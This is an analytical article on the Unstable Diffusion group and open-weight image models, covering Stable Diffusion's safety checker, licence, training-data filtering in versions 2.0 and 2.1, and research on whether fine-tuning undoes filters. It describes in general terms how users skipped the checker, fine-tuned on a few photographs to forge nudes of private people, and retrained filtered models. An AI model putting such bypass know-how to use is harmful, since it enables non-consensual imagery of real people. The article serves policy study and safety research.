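# Unstable Diffusion and the misuse of open-weight image models

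## Stable Diffusion's open release and the group that formed around it

Unstable Diffusion is an online group that formed in August 2022 to make sexual images with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. Stability AI, a London start-up, and its academic and commercial partners had just published the complete model, so anyone with a decent graphics card could download it and run it at home. The group later sought money to build its own model with fewer restrictions. By then it had become a standard example in arguments over "open weights", trained models that anyone can download, run and alter.

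Critics of open release cite the case because the safeguards failed almost at once. In autumn 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew noted in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that OpenAI had guarded its image generator, DALL-E 2, with some care, yet a comparable model was publicly available less than five months later. They feared the same would happen with more dangerous systems. More sceptical researchers ask how much harm an open model adds to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call this added harm the marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They applied the test to a 2023 study of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. They found that the study tied the growth of NCII services to open models but did not compare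 open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

### How the model works, and what changes when its weights are public

A text-to-image model starts from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion's came from LAION-5B, a public list of over five billion web images with captions that the German non-profit LAION compiled; Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, puts the number used in training at 2.3 billion. The developers compress each picture into a smaller array of numbers, add random noise to it, and have a neural network guess what noise they added. Write ε for the noise, z for the noisy array, t for the noise level and c for the caption in numerical form. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the average of

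‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²

which is the squared gap between the true noise and the network's guess. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the Munich research group that developed the model with the company Runway, lists 431,000 such training steps for the earliest version alone. Over that many steps the network picks up which visual patterns go with which words. To make a new picture, the program begins with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, steering by the user's caption, until an image remains.

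The finished model therefore stores associations, which a prompt can combine in ways that no training picture did. The card's stock example is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The content of the training pictures matters a good deal. The card listed filters for image size, estimated beauty and watermarks, but none for nudity. It warned that LAION-5B "contains adult material" and that the model was not fit for use in products without further safety mechanisms.

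Training produces a file of numbers called the weights. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights on its own servers, so every request passed through the company, which could refuse a prompt, screen the result or ban the user. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive content out of it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that researchers did later get some sexual images from DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of anyone using it at scale to make NCII of chosen individuals. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, without those controls and without anyone else seeing their prompts. The developer also cannot recall the weights, because every download is a complete copy. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stable Diffusion needed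 under 10 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card and produced an image in a few seconds.

Publishing a model also lets people fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images to add or strengthen an ability. The developers estimated that the original training took about 150,000 hours of processor time. Fine-tuning builds on that work and needs far less. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model on drawings to get a particular style, or on explicit photographs to improve its explicit images. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth reduced the number of images needed to three to five pictures of a single subject, which could be an object, an animal or a private individual. Kamachee and colleagues write that before then, people who misused Stable Diffusion for NCII had mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces the model could already reproduce. Afterwards, they could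 target a private individual with a few photographs from a social media account.

### The safeguards of August 2022

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, acknowledged that some people would misuse the model. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* quotes him as saying that a percentage of people are "simply unpleasant and weird", that the technology would spread in any case, and that it was "paternalistic" not to trust society with it. He added that free availability would let the community build countermeasures. In a statement to a US House subcommittee the following May, Stability AI (2023) gave the more commercial reason that open release lets developers use, integrate and adapt the model to build new applications.

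The company took two precautions before the public release. It ran a test phase, in which more than 10,000 people made 1.7 million images a day, and then offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. It is hard to tell how much the testing improved safety. Stability AI wrote that the images had given it "numerous insights", but Kamachee and colleagues found no report of any testing aimed at NCII. Applicants for the weights had to give an email address and a justification, but the application process did not last long enough to matter, because someone leaked the weights online a few days before the planned release on 22 August.

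The public release came with a licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which lets anyone use, fine-tune and redistribute the model if they pass the same restrictions on to the next user. The restrictions prohibit unlawful uses, the exploitation of minors, defamation and harassment, among other things. They do not prohibit adult content as such or mention NCII by name, although the clauses on harassment and unlawful use would cover most NCII. Users are responsible for whatever they generate. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which would be hard to do once someone has downloaded the model.

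Such a licence is hard to enforce against a user who ignores it. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, observes that developers know that terms in a text file do not by themselves stop anyone. Lawyers cost money, and a lawsuit can recover only what the defendant has, which may be little more than a promise to stop. He does not conclude that such terms are pointless, and they probably do influence a company that can be identified and has money to lose. Enforcing them against an anonymous person at home is harder, because the licensor would first have to learn of the breach.

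The remaining safeguard was a safety checker, a separate program in Stable Diffusion's software package that examines each picture after the model has made it. According to Boykis, the checker converts the picture into a list of numbers using CLIP, a network that places images and words in a common space. It then measures how similar that list is to each of 17 stored lists, which stand for sexual concepts. If the similarity to any one of them exceeds a set threshold, the user gets a black rectangle. The method is crude, and it blacked out a picture of dolphins that Boykis had asked for. According to *Add safety module functionality to readme*, which natolambert submitted for the model's documentation, the developers kept the 17 concepts secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Researchers worked them out within months.

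Secrecy was irrelevant for home users, however, because they could choose not to run the checker. It is separate from the model's weights and runs only after an image has been generated. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the checker's settings as readily adjustable by users and gave its purpose as removing outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". The checker therefore did not protect other people from users who wanted to make pictures of them.

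### From subreddit to Discord server

Unstable Diffusion began as a subreddit, a forum on Reddit. Baio (2022), in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*, recorded that Reddit banned three forums for sexual Stable Diffusion images two days after the model's public release. Casper and colleagues name three banned forums, including r/unstablediffusion, and say Reddit banned them under its rule against non-consensual intimate media. Baio presumed that a rush of fake celebrity nudes had prompted the bans. That is likely, but neither Baio nor Casper and colleagues examined what members had posted in each forum, so the ban is weak evidence of how much of the group's early output was non-consensual intimate imagery and how much showed people who do not exist.

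Members regrouped on Discord, a chat service where communities run their own servers, and built a bot there that replied to typed descriptions with pictures. People no longer needed a graphics card or technical skill, so many more could take part. The bot also gave the organisers roughly the control OpenAI had kept for itself, because requests went through them and they could refuse some. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* reports that one administrator told TechCrunch the server was an "ethical" space with limits on requests for named individuals. Such rules could apply to the bot and the channels, but not to members who ran the model at home.

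The organisers presented the server as a refuge for artists and defended adult content as a legitimate form of expression. Their fullest public statement comes from the page of a fundraising campaign that Kickstarter suspended in December 2022. According to Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]*, they described a grassroots effort to "reject the limiting rules of corporate AI companies" and compared what was coming to the invention of the printing press. After the suspension they promised to go on defending "the freedom to create". Kotaku remarked that the organisers took great care not to spell out on the page what the model was for. Because the page was a pitch to donors, it is better evidence of how the organisers wished to appear than of what members made.

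Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, made one of the earliest extended objections in *Unstable Diffusion*, a column of 14 November (Gupta, 2022). His first concern was consent, since someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs of a particular person can produce endless sexual images in that person's likeness. Platforms often catch known abusive images by matching a digital fingerprint of the file, which fails when every picture is new. The victim has to keep denying things that never happened, some of them plausible because the images show places she really visits, and at the time she had hardly any recourse. Gupta was also concerned about the content moderators who would have to look at the images. He urged developers to consider how a model could be used together with a chatbot and a forum, where members trade tips and improve quickly, and he noted that controls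 on a hosted version matter less when people can modify an open one.

The column is limited as evidence. Gupta had studied discussions on Reddit but had not examined the Discord server, which he called "short-lived" with a question mark, though it was about to launch a campaign. He also treats anyone who sets out to make a sexual image as malicious, an assumption the group disputed. His argument about fine-tuning on a victim's photographs does not depend on that assumption and is the stronger part of the column.

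Artists also objected to the use of their work as training data. Baio and the programmer Simon Willison had examined Stable Diffusion's training data, and Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) reported that they found a considerable volume of copyrighted and original work by people who did not know it was being used. Willison (2022) compared using such models to eating meat. He respected those who would refuse and said he would gladly promote a "vegan" model trained only on out-of-copyright pictures, but he continued to use the existing ones. The grievance is stronger when the model is pornographic. Gupta observed that users add artists' names to prompts because this gives better results, so illustrators who would never draw pornography find their style attached to it. The group's fundraising plan called for 75 million training images, including about 25 million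 from the portfolio sites ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, and another 25 million photographs, whose subjects had at most agreed to the original picture.

### Three kinds of image and one ability

Much of the debate slides between sexual images in general and sexual images of a victim. It helps to keep three things apart.

Consensual or fictional adult images show real adults who have agreed to be depicted, or invented adults. Many countries permit them, within limits. The objections above about training data still apply, since even an invented body derives from pictures of real ones, but these images don't show any identifiable person naked without their consent.

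Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) harms the person it depicts even when nobody mistakes it for a photograph of a real event. Casper and colleagues describe a journalist whose likeness appeared in a forged sex video years before Stable Diffusion. She received death threats and stopped writing for months.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes generated images as well as photographs. Consent is not a defence, because a child cannot give it, and many jurisdictions ban such images even when no real child appears in them. Generated images are still linked to real children, because LAION-5B itself contained CSAM, as Kamachee and colleagues note.

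A model needs much the same ability to produce all of these. Once it can render a convincing naked body, the difference between an image of a fictional adult and NCII is whose face is on it and whether that person consented. Consent isn't visible in an image, so one of two identical files can be NCII while the other is not. CSAM can usually be recognized from the image itself, but a model may be able to produce it without having trained on any. If the model has learned explicit content from some pictures and the appearance of children from others, a user may be able to combine them.

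The group's organisers seem to have understood this, because their guidelines promised to exclude all children from their datasets so as to rule out abuse "using our API", meaning through their hosted service. Removing one of the two ingredients is sensible, but the organisers also promised an open-source model, which others could fine-tune on whatever they liked. And if the organisers built it on an existing model, that model would already have learned from pictures of children.

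The safeguards of August 2022 fit these distinctions badly. The safety checker tested only whether an image was explicit, so even when it ran, it could not distinguish a couple's private fantasy from a forged nude of a classmate. The licence set more sensible limits, prohibiting unlawful use, harm to minors and harassment, but provided no way to enforce them on people running the model at home. When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 that November, it targeted the model's ability to generate sexual images at all, including lawful ones of adults.

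## Stability AI's filtering of sexual images from Stable Diffusion 2.0

On 24 November 2022, three months after the first public release, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0. Anyone could again download the weights, but the company had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Home users could simply skip version 1's safety checker, but the filtering is harder to get round because they have to train the model further or find a version that someone else has already trained.

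Companies that keep their models on their own servers need such a filter less. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* pointed out that Midjourney, a closed competitor, could train on sexual images and then refuse sexual prompts. Stability AI could not see the prompts people typed on their own computers, so it had to filter the images before release.

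### From classifier score to training set

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company's DeepFloyd team first picked out an "aesthetic subset" of LAION-5B, and the developers then removed adult content with a classifier that LAION had built. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the thresholds. The classifier, which is based on CLIP, gives each image a punsafe score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is sexually explicit. A second program predicts how attractive people would find the image. An image x stayed in the training set only if

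punsafe(x) < 0.1 and aesthetic(x) ≥ 4.5

The developers then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining images. They ran 550,000 steps on small images and another 850,000 on larger ones, with 2,048 images in each step. Starting from scratch was expensive, but The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Mostaque defended it on the grounds that taking something out of a trained model is difficult, while adding it is much easier.

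A threshold of 0.1 is strict, or "conservative" in the words of the model card. The filter removes an image even when the classifier gives it an 85% chance of being harmless. The table shows which of three images the filter removes at this threshold and at the looser one Stability AI adopted two weeks later. The scores are invented, and all three images are assumed to pass the aesthetic test.

| Image | Invented punsafe score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.98 |
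|---|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit photograph | 0.30 | Dropped | Kept |
| Nude | 0.95 | Dropped | Kept |
| Explicit sexual image | 0.99 | Dropped | Dropped |

The score measures the classifier's confidence, not how explicit the picture is. An explicit image that the classifier fails to recognise can score 0.05 and stay in the dataset, while a harmless photograph with a lot of bare skin may be removed. Stability AI did not claim that the filtered data was free of explicit images. Its release notes, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), describe "efforts" to reduce explicit material and advise against using the weights in products without additional safety mechanisms.

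### The looser filter in version 2.1

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company explained that the first filter had "dramatically" cut the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It had therefore made the filter less aggressive to reduce false positives. This is plausible because a threshold of 0.1 would catch many ordinary pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. The 2.0 model card also includes a warning that faces and people "may not be generated properly", but this is weak support because the developers based that card on the version 1 card.

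Stability AI loosened the filter late in training. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the 768-pixel version, lists 55,000 further steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at 0.98. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 steps at 0.98 for the 512-pixel version. Based on the cards' step counts, the looser filter was used for about 8% of all training for the larger version and 14% for the smaller. Those shares may understate its influence, since even a short period of fine-tuning can change what a model produces.

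Stability AI said that the new filter "still stripped out adult content", but at 0.98 it removed only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly adult. The amount of nudity that returned depends on how many nude images scored between 0.1 and 0.98, which the company did not report in the announcement or on the model cards. The cards are also confusing, since Microsoft's page gives the 0.98 threshold at the top but describes the training data further down as filtered at 0.1. Someone who read only the lower passage would think that 2.1 was filtered as strictly as 2.0. A test of "Stable Diffusion 2" means little unless the tester specifies the version.

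### Mostaque's choice between children and sexual images

Mostaque explained the filter on the software's Discord server. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes him as saying that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", so the choice was to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw".

The argument is that these models can combine what they have learned, so a model trained on both images of children and sexual images can produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Since the company cannot block requests once the weights are public, it has to leave one of the two kinds of image out of the training data.

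Child-safety specialists later adopted the same reasoning in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-protection organisation Thorn wrote with Stability AI and others. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI committed to keeping images of children and sexual images apart in its training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a developer must filter out at least one of the two.

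None of this settles whether to remove images of children or sexual images from the training data. Creţu and colleagues chose to study the removal of children, partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Unstable Diffusion made the same choice for its own planned model, so it seems to have accepted Mostaque's premise but not his solution, which was to remove sexual images. His solution is better for adult victims, though, because a model that has seen few naked bodies is less useful for forging a nude of a colleague. Removing images of children makes such forgeries no harder. The drawback of his solution is that it limits people who want lawful sexual images of adults, who were the only people Unstable Diffusion served.

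According to The Decoder, Mostaque told critics that users who wanted NSFW content could fine-tune the model on it. He also said that no critic had given him a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that contained both sexual images and images of children.

The first answer is hard to reconcile with his original argument. Version 2 had still been trained on images of children, so anyone who trained it further on sexual images would recreate the combination he had said an open model could not have. His argument therefore fails as a claim about what people would be able to make. It would have failed even without fine-tuning, because version 1 had been trained on both kinds of image and many people already had a copy.

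Filtering works better as a rule about what Stability AI itself should publish. Mostaque had taken roughly this position in a question-and-answer session with users in October 2022. According to imaginAIry's transcript, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, he said that whatever is legal should be allowed, and that users could "train it back in" if the company could not legally release something. On this view, Stability AI is responsible for the model it releases and users for what they add. That is a consistent view of responsibility, but a much more modest aim than preventing abuse.

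The filter could also deter some abuse by making it more trouble. Someone with the unmodified version 2 would need suitable images, patience and a little skill to restore the model's ability to make sexual images, and some people would give up. But once one person has done the work and shared the result, nobody else has to. Creţu and colleagues propose a demanding standard for open models, under which adapting a model for abuse should take about as much effort as training it from scratch. They estimate that common methods of adaptation take less than an hour on a small graphics processor, a tiny fraction of what the original training took.

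Mostaque made a stronger claim to politicians than to users. In a written statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Stability AI (2023) said that filtering the training data "can help to prevent users from generating harmful images in the first place". This fairly describes the model as released, but the passage omits that users could add the missing images back, an option Mostaque had offered to disappointed users six months earlier.

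Version 2.1 makes the rule look even less absolute. If many nudes scored between the two thresholds, the company had put some sexual or near-sexual images back alongside pictures of children. It could reply that the most explicit images were still excluded, and that those matter most for CSAM. But the rule would then depend on how much explicit material is too much, which "get rid of the nsfw" does not specify.

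### The charge of censorship

Unstable Diffusion's organisers objected to the filter, writing in their fundraising campaign, which Kotaku quotes, that the last company releasing open image models had "succumbed to investor pressure" and published a "heavily neutered" version. They offered no evidence about investors. Political pressure is better documented. *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022) recounts that on 22 September the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged the National Security Advisor and the White House science office to restrict access to open image generators. Mostaque mentioned her request in the October session, along with moves in the European Parliament, and said that his developers wanted more time before the next release because of "edge cases of danger". Such pressure probably contributed to the filter, though Stability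 AI may also have been sincerely worried about CSAM, which was one of the things that alarmed politicians.

A moderator of the group's Discord server told The Decoder that "an artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything" and that the new tools should not be blocked either. A Reddit user quoted by The Verge called the filter censorship and said the choice belonged "in the hands of the end user".

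The comparison with a brush is a reasonable objection to a company deciding which lawful pictures adults may make. But it leaves Mostaque's point about children unanswered, and unlike a brush, an image generator lets someone who cannot draw make a convincing photograph of a real person in seconds.

"Censorship" is also a strong word for what Stability AI did, since it didn't stop anyone from using version 1 and allowed people to modify version 2. Some users made the same point at the time, and one told others not to "freak out". Still, the complaint has some substance, because few people could afford to build an alternative. At the $4 an hour that Mostaque quoted, the 150,000 processor hours behind the original model cost about $600,000. If only a handful of organisations can pay that and only one of them gives the result away, nearly everyone else starts from that organisation's choice of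 training data.

### The new text encoder

Version 2 also disappointed people because prompts that named celebrities or living artists no longer worked well, and many users blamed the filter. Their usual example was Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name users had added to prompts to get more polished pictures.

The main cause seems instead to have been a change of text encoder, the component that turns the user's words into the numbers that guide the removal of noise. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained with Stability AI's support. If the encoder has seldom seen an artist's name next to their pictures, the numbers it produces for that name give the image model little guidance. The pictures may still be in the training data, but using the name in a prompt no longer steers the model toward images like them.

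Mostaque told The Verge that there had been "no specific filtering of artists". He said on Discord that OpenAI's data had contained "loads of celebrities and artists" and that LAION's did not. The Algorithmic Bridge disagreed, saying that the company had deleted famous artists' names from the image labels. It cited no document for this, and the release notes and model card mention no such step. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, also attributed the loss of the Rutkowski effect to the encoder. When The Verge asked Mostaque whether the changes were meant to prevent lawsuits, he did not answer. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that they were.

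The distinction matters for NCII because a forged nude needs both a body and a recognisable face. The filter made the model worse at generating naked bodies, and the new encoder made it worse at generating famous faces, so an actress may have gained some protection from each. The encoder change did not protect a private individual, because the model could never generate her face from her name and an abuser would have had to supply photographs of her anyway. Because version 2 included both changes, comparing it with version 1 cannot isolate the effect of the filter. If version 2 produced fewer fake celebrity nudes, or if users avoided it, either change could be responsible.

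### Ways round the filter

The easiest way to avoid the filtering was to keep using version 1. The new release did not affect existing copies, so people who wanted sexual images had no need to upgrade.

Others fine-tuned version 1, which could already depict nudity to some degree, to improve the anatomy in its images or give them a particular style. The best-documented modified model of the period came from NovelAI, a subscription service whose engineers had published a list of their improvements to Stable Diffusion. Mostaque said in October that someone had stolen NovelAI's code. According to the commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge, its first image model, which the company had meant to keep private, leaked too.

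Fine-tuning version 2 to produce sexual images took more work than fine-tuning earlier versions, because users had to supply the kind of images the filter had removed. Mostaque still encouraged people to build on the model, comparing it to a pizza base to which they could add whatever they liked. Teaching a model one face or style takes only a few pictures, and Microsoft offered this kind of fine-tuning for version 2.1 on its cloud service. But restoring a general ability to draw naked bodies in any pose takes a larger and more varied collection, and the commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge thought only companies could afford it.

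According to CBR, Unstable Diffusion's stated aim was a model that could "better handle human anatomy". Game World Observer (2022) quotes the plan from the campaign page, in which about 25 million of the 75 million images would be anime and cosplay pictures, alongside the art-site pictures and photographs.

Unstable Diffusion's organisers would most likely have had to build their "new model" on an existing one. Their campaign had raised about $56,000 when Kickstarter suspended it, less than a tenth of what Mostaque said the original Stable Diffusion cost to train. Seventy-five million images is also a small collection for a new general-purpose model, though a large one for fine-tuning. It is roughly 3% of the 2.3 billion used to train the first Stable Diffusion.

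The organisers' choice of images also made their promise about children harder to keep. Creţu and colleagues found that no current automated method catches every child in a large image collection. They count drawn children as well as photographed ones, because a model can learn a child's shape from a drawing and apply it to a realistic body. A third of the planned collection was anime and cosplay. Anime characters often have no stated age, and adults are commonly drawn with childlike faces, so the organisers would have had to make millions of uncertain judgements about which characters were children.

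## What model tests and usage counts show about filtering

Researchers have measured the effect of Stability AI's filter in two ways. Some gave the same prompts to several versions of Stable Diffusion and found a modest drop in explicit images after the filter. Others counted the models that people had built on each version and shared online, and found an enormous drop.

### Tests on fixed prompts

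Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, compared 11 image models on more than 4,700 user-written prompts that were unusually likely to produce offensive pictures. Each model made ten images per prompt, and two automatic classifiers judged the results. On the sexual prompts, the classifiers flagged 29% of the images from version 1.5, 23% from version 2.0 and 22% from version 2.1. Brack and colleagues concluded that the filter "only slightly reduces" such output. One classifier tends to flag harmless pictures, which raises all three figures and may hide a somewhat larger proportional drop.

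Creţu and colleagues offer a way to turn such percentages into effort. If a fraction r of a model's images are of the wanted kind, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and they measure difficulty by the smallest n that brings this chance to 95%. Someone drawing prompts at random from the sexual part of the benchmark would need 9 images from version 1.5, 12 from version 2.0 and 13 from version 2.1. At a few seconds an image, that is very little extra work.

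Version 2.1 did no worse than 2.0, although Stability AI had loosened the filter for that version. Perhaps few nudes scored between the two thresholds, or perhaps the model learned little from them in the short final stretch of training.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, found a larger drop. They ran 1,334 prompts, again with ten images each. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5 and 14.4% from version 2.1, a fall of just under a third. Explicit words had less effect on version 2.1, but it still produced images of naked women in response to some prompts about art.

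Their choice of prompts probably exaggerates the improvement. Wu and colleagues took 400 of them from collections of user prompts, choosing only prompts whose original image had been flagged as NSFW. Most of those images presumably came from version 1, so almost any other model would score lower on these prompts, filtered or not. The prompts in Brack and colleagues' benchmark also came from Stable Diffusion users and may have the same bias.

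The new text encoder is another possible cause of the drop. Brack and colleagues tested MultiFusion, which joins version 1.4's image generator, trained on unfiltered data, to a different encoder. The classifiers flagged 22% of its images, the same as for version 2.1. They flagged 27% of the images from a second model with a replacement encoder. So changing the encoder can lower the rate as much as Stability AI's filter appeared to, but it does not always do so.

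Brack and colleagues preferred to leave the training data unchanged and tell the model what to avoid each time it generates an image. Their best method cut version 1.5's rate from 29% to 5%. This helps people who don't want to see nudity, but a home user who does can leave out the instruction, just as they can leave out the safety checker.

### Counting models on Civitai

To see what people did with each version, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models fine-tuned for NSFW images, and counted the models tagged NSFW. The table shows their counts beside the prompt test results and includes SDXL, the successor that Stability AI released in July 2023. The prompt tests used versions 1.5 and 2.1, while the Civitai counts cover every release in each generation.

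| Version | Images flagged, Brack and colleagues | Images flagged, Wu and colleagues | NSFW models on Civitai | NSFW models per SFW model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 21% | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 22% | 14% | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not tested | 11% | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Searches for images showed a similar pattern. Three explicit search terms returned at least 179,345 hits for version 1, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for version 2.

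The number of NSFW models fell about 200-fold from version 1 to version 2. The last column gives the ratio of NSFW models to "safe for work" (SFW) ones, so dividing the NSFW count by it gives the number of SFW models, about 75,700 for version 1 and 930 for version 2. SFW models therefore fell about 81-fold, and the ratio fell about 2.5-fold. At version 1's ratio, 930 SFW models would correspond to about 456 NSFW models instead of 186. The lower ratio therefore explains only about 270 of the nearly 37,000 fewer NSFW models. The rest of the drop occurred because people built very few models of any kind on version 2.

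The filter may still be why people stayed away from version 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that the community had abandoned it because it could not generate NSFW content. Hobbyists who came for sexual images may also have made many of the SFW models and tools, in which case losing them would have shrunk both counts. But another user they quote complained about celebrities and artists as well as NSFW content, and the encoder is a better explanation for the first two complaints. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which would have annoyed users with no interest in nudity. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture or community preferences may have contributed, and the counts cannot separate these causes.

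Even if the filter did drive people away, they could go back to version 1. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, almost three times as many as Flux.1-Dev, a much newer open model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that the NSFW share of images posted on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of 2024. The filter did not stop the growth of sexual image-making. It might have had more effect on the first release, when users had no comparable open model to fall back on.

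The counts are also only a rough guide to abuse. The NSFW tag covers lawful images of fictional adults, and some popular models produce only cartoons. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's general NSFW use correlates with its use for NCII, because searching for NCII directly raises legal and ethical problems. Civitai had banned models of real people by the time they collected their data, so the models most relevant to NCII were largely gone from the site.

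### The disagreement over SDXL

SDXL had the lowest rate of flagged images in Wu and colleagues' test and the highest NSFW ratio on Civitai. These findings are compatible because the prompt test measures what the unmodified model draws, while the Civitai count measures what people have made of it by fine-tuning. A model that seldom produces nudity before fine-tuning can still learn to do so quickly.

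SDXL was attractive to fine-tune for any purpose because it made better pictures and its image network was about three times the size of its predecessors'. That helps explain the large number of NSFW models, but not why they made up a larger share of the total. Timing may be part of the reason, since SDXL arrived while Civitai as a whole was shifting towards NSFW content.

The training data could be another reason, but Stability AI did not disclose whether it had filtered the data for SDXL. Wu and colleagues saw fewer explicit images and speculated that it had. Kamachee and colleagues saw heavy NSFW use and inferred that the company had gone back to training on NSFW content. Both groups guessed at the training data from their own results, so SDXL is not independent evidence that unfiltered training data lead to NSFW use. Without SDXL, the case for filtering depends on a comparison between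 versions 1 and 2, which has the confounders already described.

Wan, a later open-weight video generator from Alibaba, complicates that case further. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content out of its training data, yet *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI "nudification" on the message board 4chan, attributes 66.5% of the videos to Wan. Alibaba described the filter in one sentence, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it was. Users did not abandon Wan as they had Stable Diffusion 2. One plausible reason is that version 2 offered them little beyond version 1, while Wan was good enough to be worth fine-tuning.

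### Retraining filtered and treated models

Creţu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of whether further training can undo a filter, although they filtered out children rather than sexual images. Testing for CSAM would have been illegal, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked human raters what the models' images showed.

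The filter made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. Even the best detection method missed 6% of the children in the data, and a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of success. After further training, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Filtering still had some effect, since the children in the filtered models' images looked about three years older.

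The researchers also simulated a perfect filter, using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 finished training. The unmodified model could not draw it. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses, as requested. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

That may be too strong for Stable Diffusion 2. A single cartoon character with a fixed appearance is much easier to learn than naked bodies in any pose, and the experiment didn't test whether people would give up because the work was tedious. But the result does show that leaving a concept out of the training data entirely doesn't guarantee that it can't be added later.

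Developers can also change a model after training, usually through concept erasure, which adjusts the weights so that the model stops drawing something it has learned. This tends to hide the ability rather than destroy it. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned erased models on harmless Pokémon pictures and found that the models then produced nudity more often. The share of images containing nudity rose from 0.7% to 5.8% in the worst case and from 1.8% to 2.3% in the mildest. The people most likely to be caught out are well-meaning users who don't know that their fine-tuning is weakening a safeguard.

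Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to make the ability hard to relearn. Their method alternates between two goals. On harmless pictures, it lowers the model's usual error in guessing the noise, so that ordinary abilities survive. On explicit pictures, it minimises

−‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖² + β · L_noise

The minus sign means that training now increases the error. L_noise measures how far the network's internal signals are from random noise, and β sets its weight. Lowering L_noise scrambles what the network has stored about explicit images, so later training has less to build on.

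Abdalla and colleagues treated Stable Diffusion 1.5 to resist retraining, then tried to retrain it on pornographic images. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps, it still produced noise or failed pictures, but it could learn harmless subjects. A model treated with ordinary erasure soon produced explicit images again, while an older method of resisting retraining worked only by damaging the model's ability to learn anything else.

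This is the most encouraging technical result for open models, but the attack was small. It used half of a set of 40 images, whereas Unstable Diffusion planned to collect 75 million. Stability AI ran 210,000 further training steps to turn version 2.0 into the larger version 2.1. Resistance to 2,500 steps might stop a hobbyist with little time, but it is weak evidence about an organised group with money. Abdalla and colleagues do not claim full immunity, and they tested the removal of only one concept at a time.

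### Whether a little extra effort helps

The main objection to all such safeguards is that unrestricted models already exist and nobody can recall them, so one developer's restraint achieves nothing. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models on eight sharing sites, as of May 2026, whose makers advertised them for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images. About 41% had copies on other sites, and 12% were still available after the original site had banned them. The total overstates the number of distinct models because it counts versions and copies separately. It also includes many models for lawful adult images or copyrighted characters. Only 935 advertised the likenesses of real people, though a user needs only one model that works.

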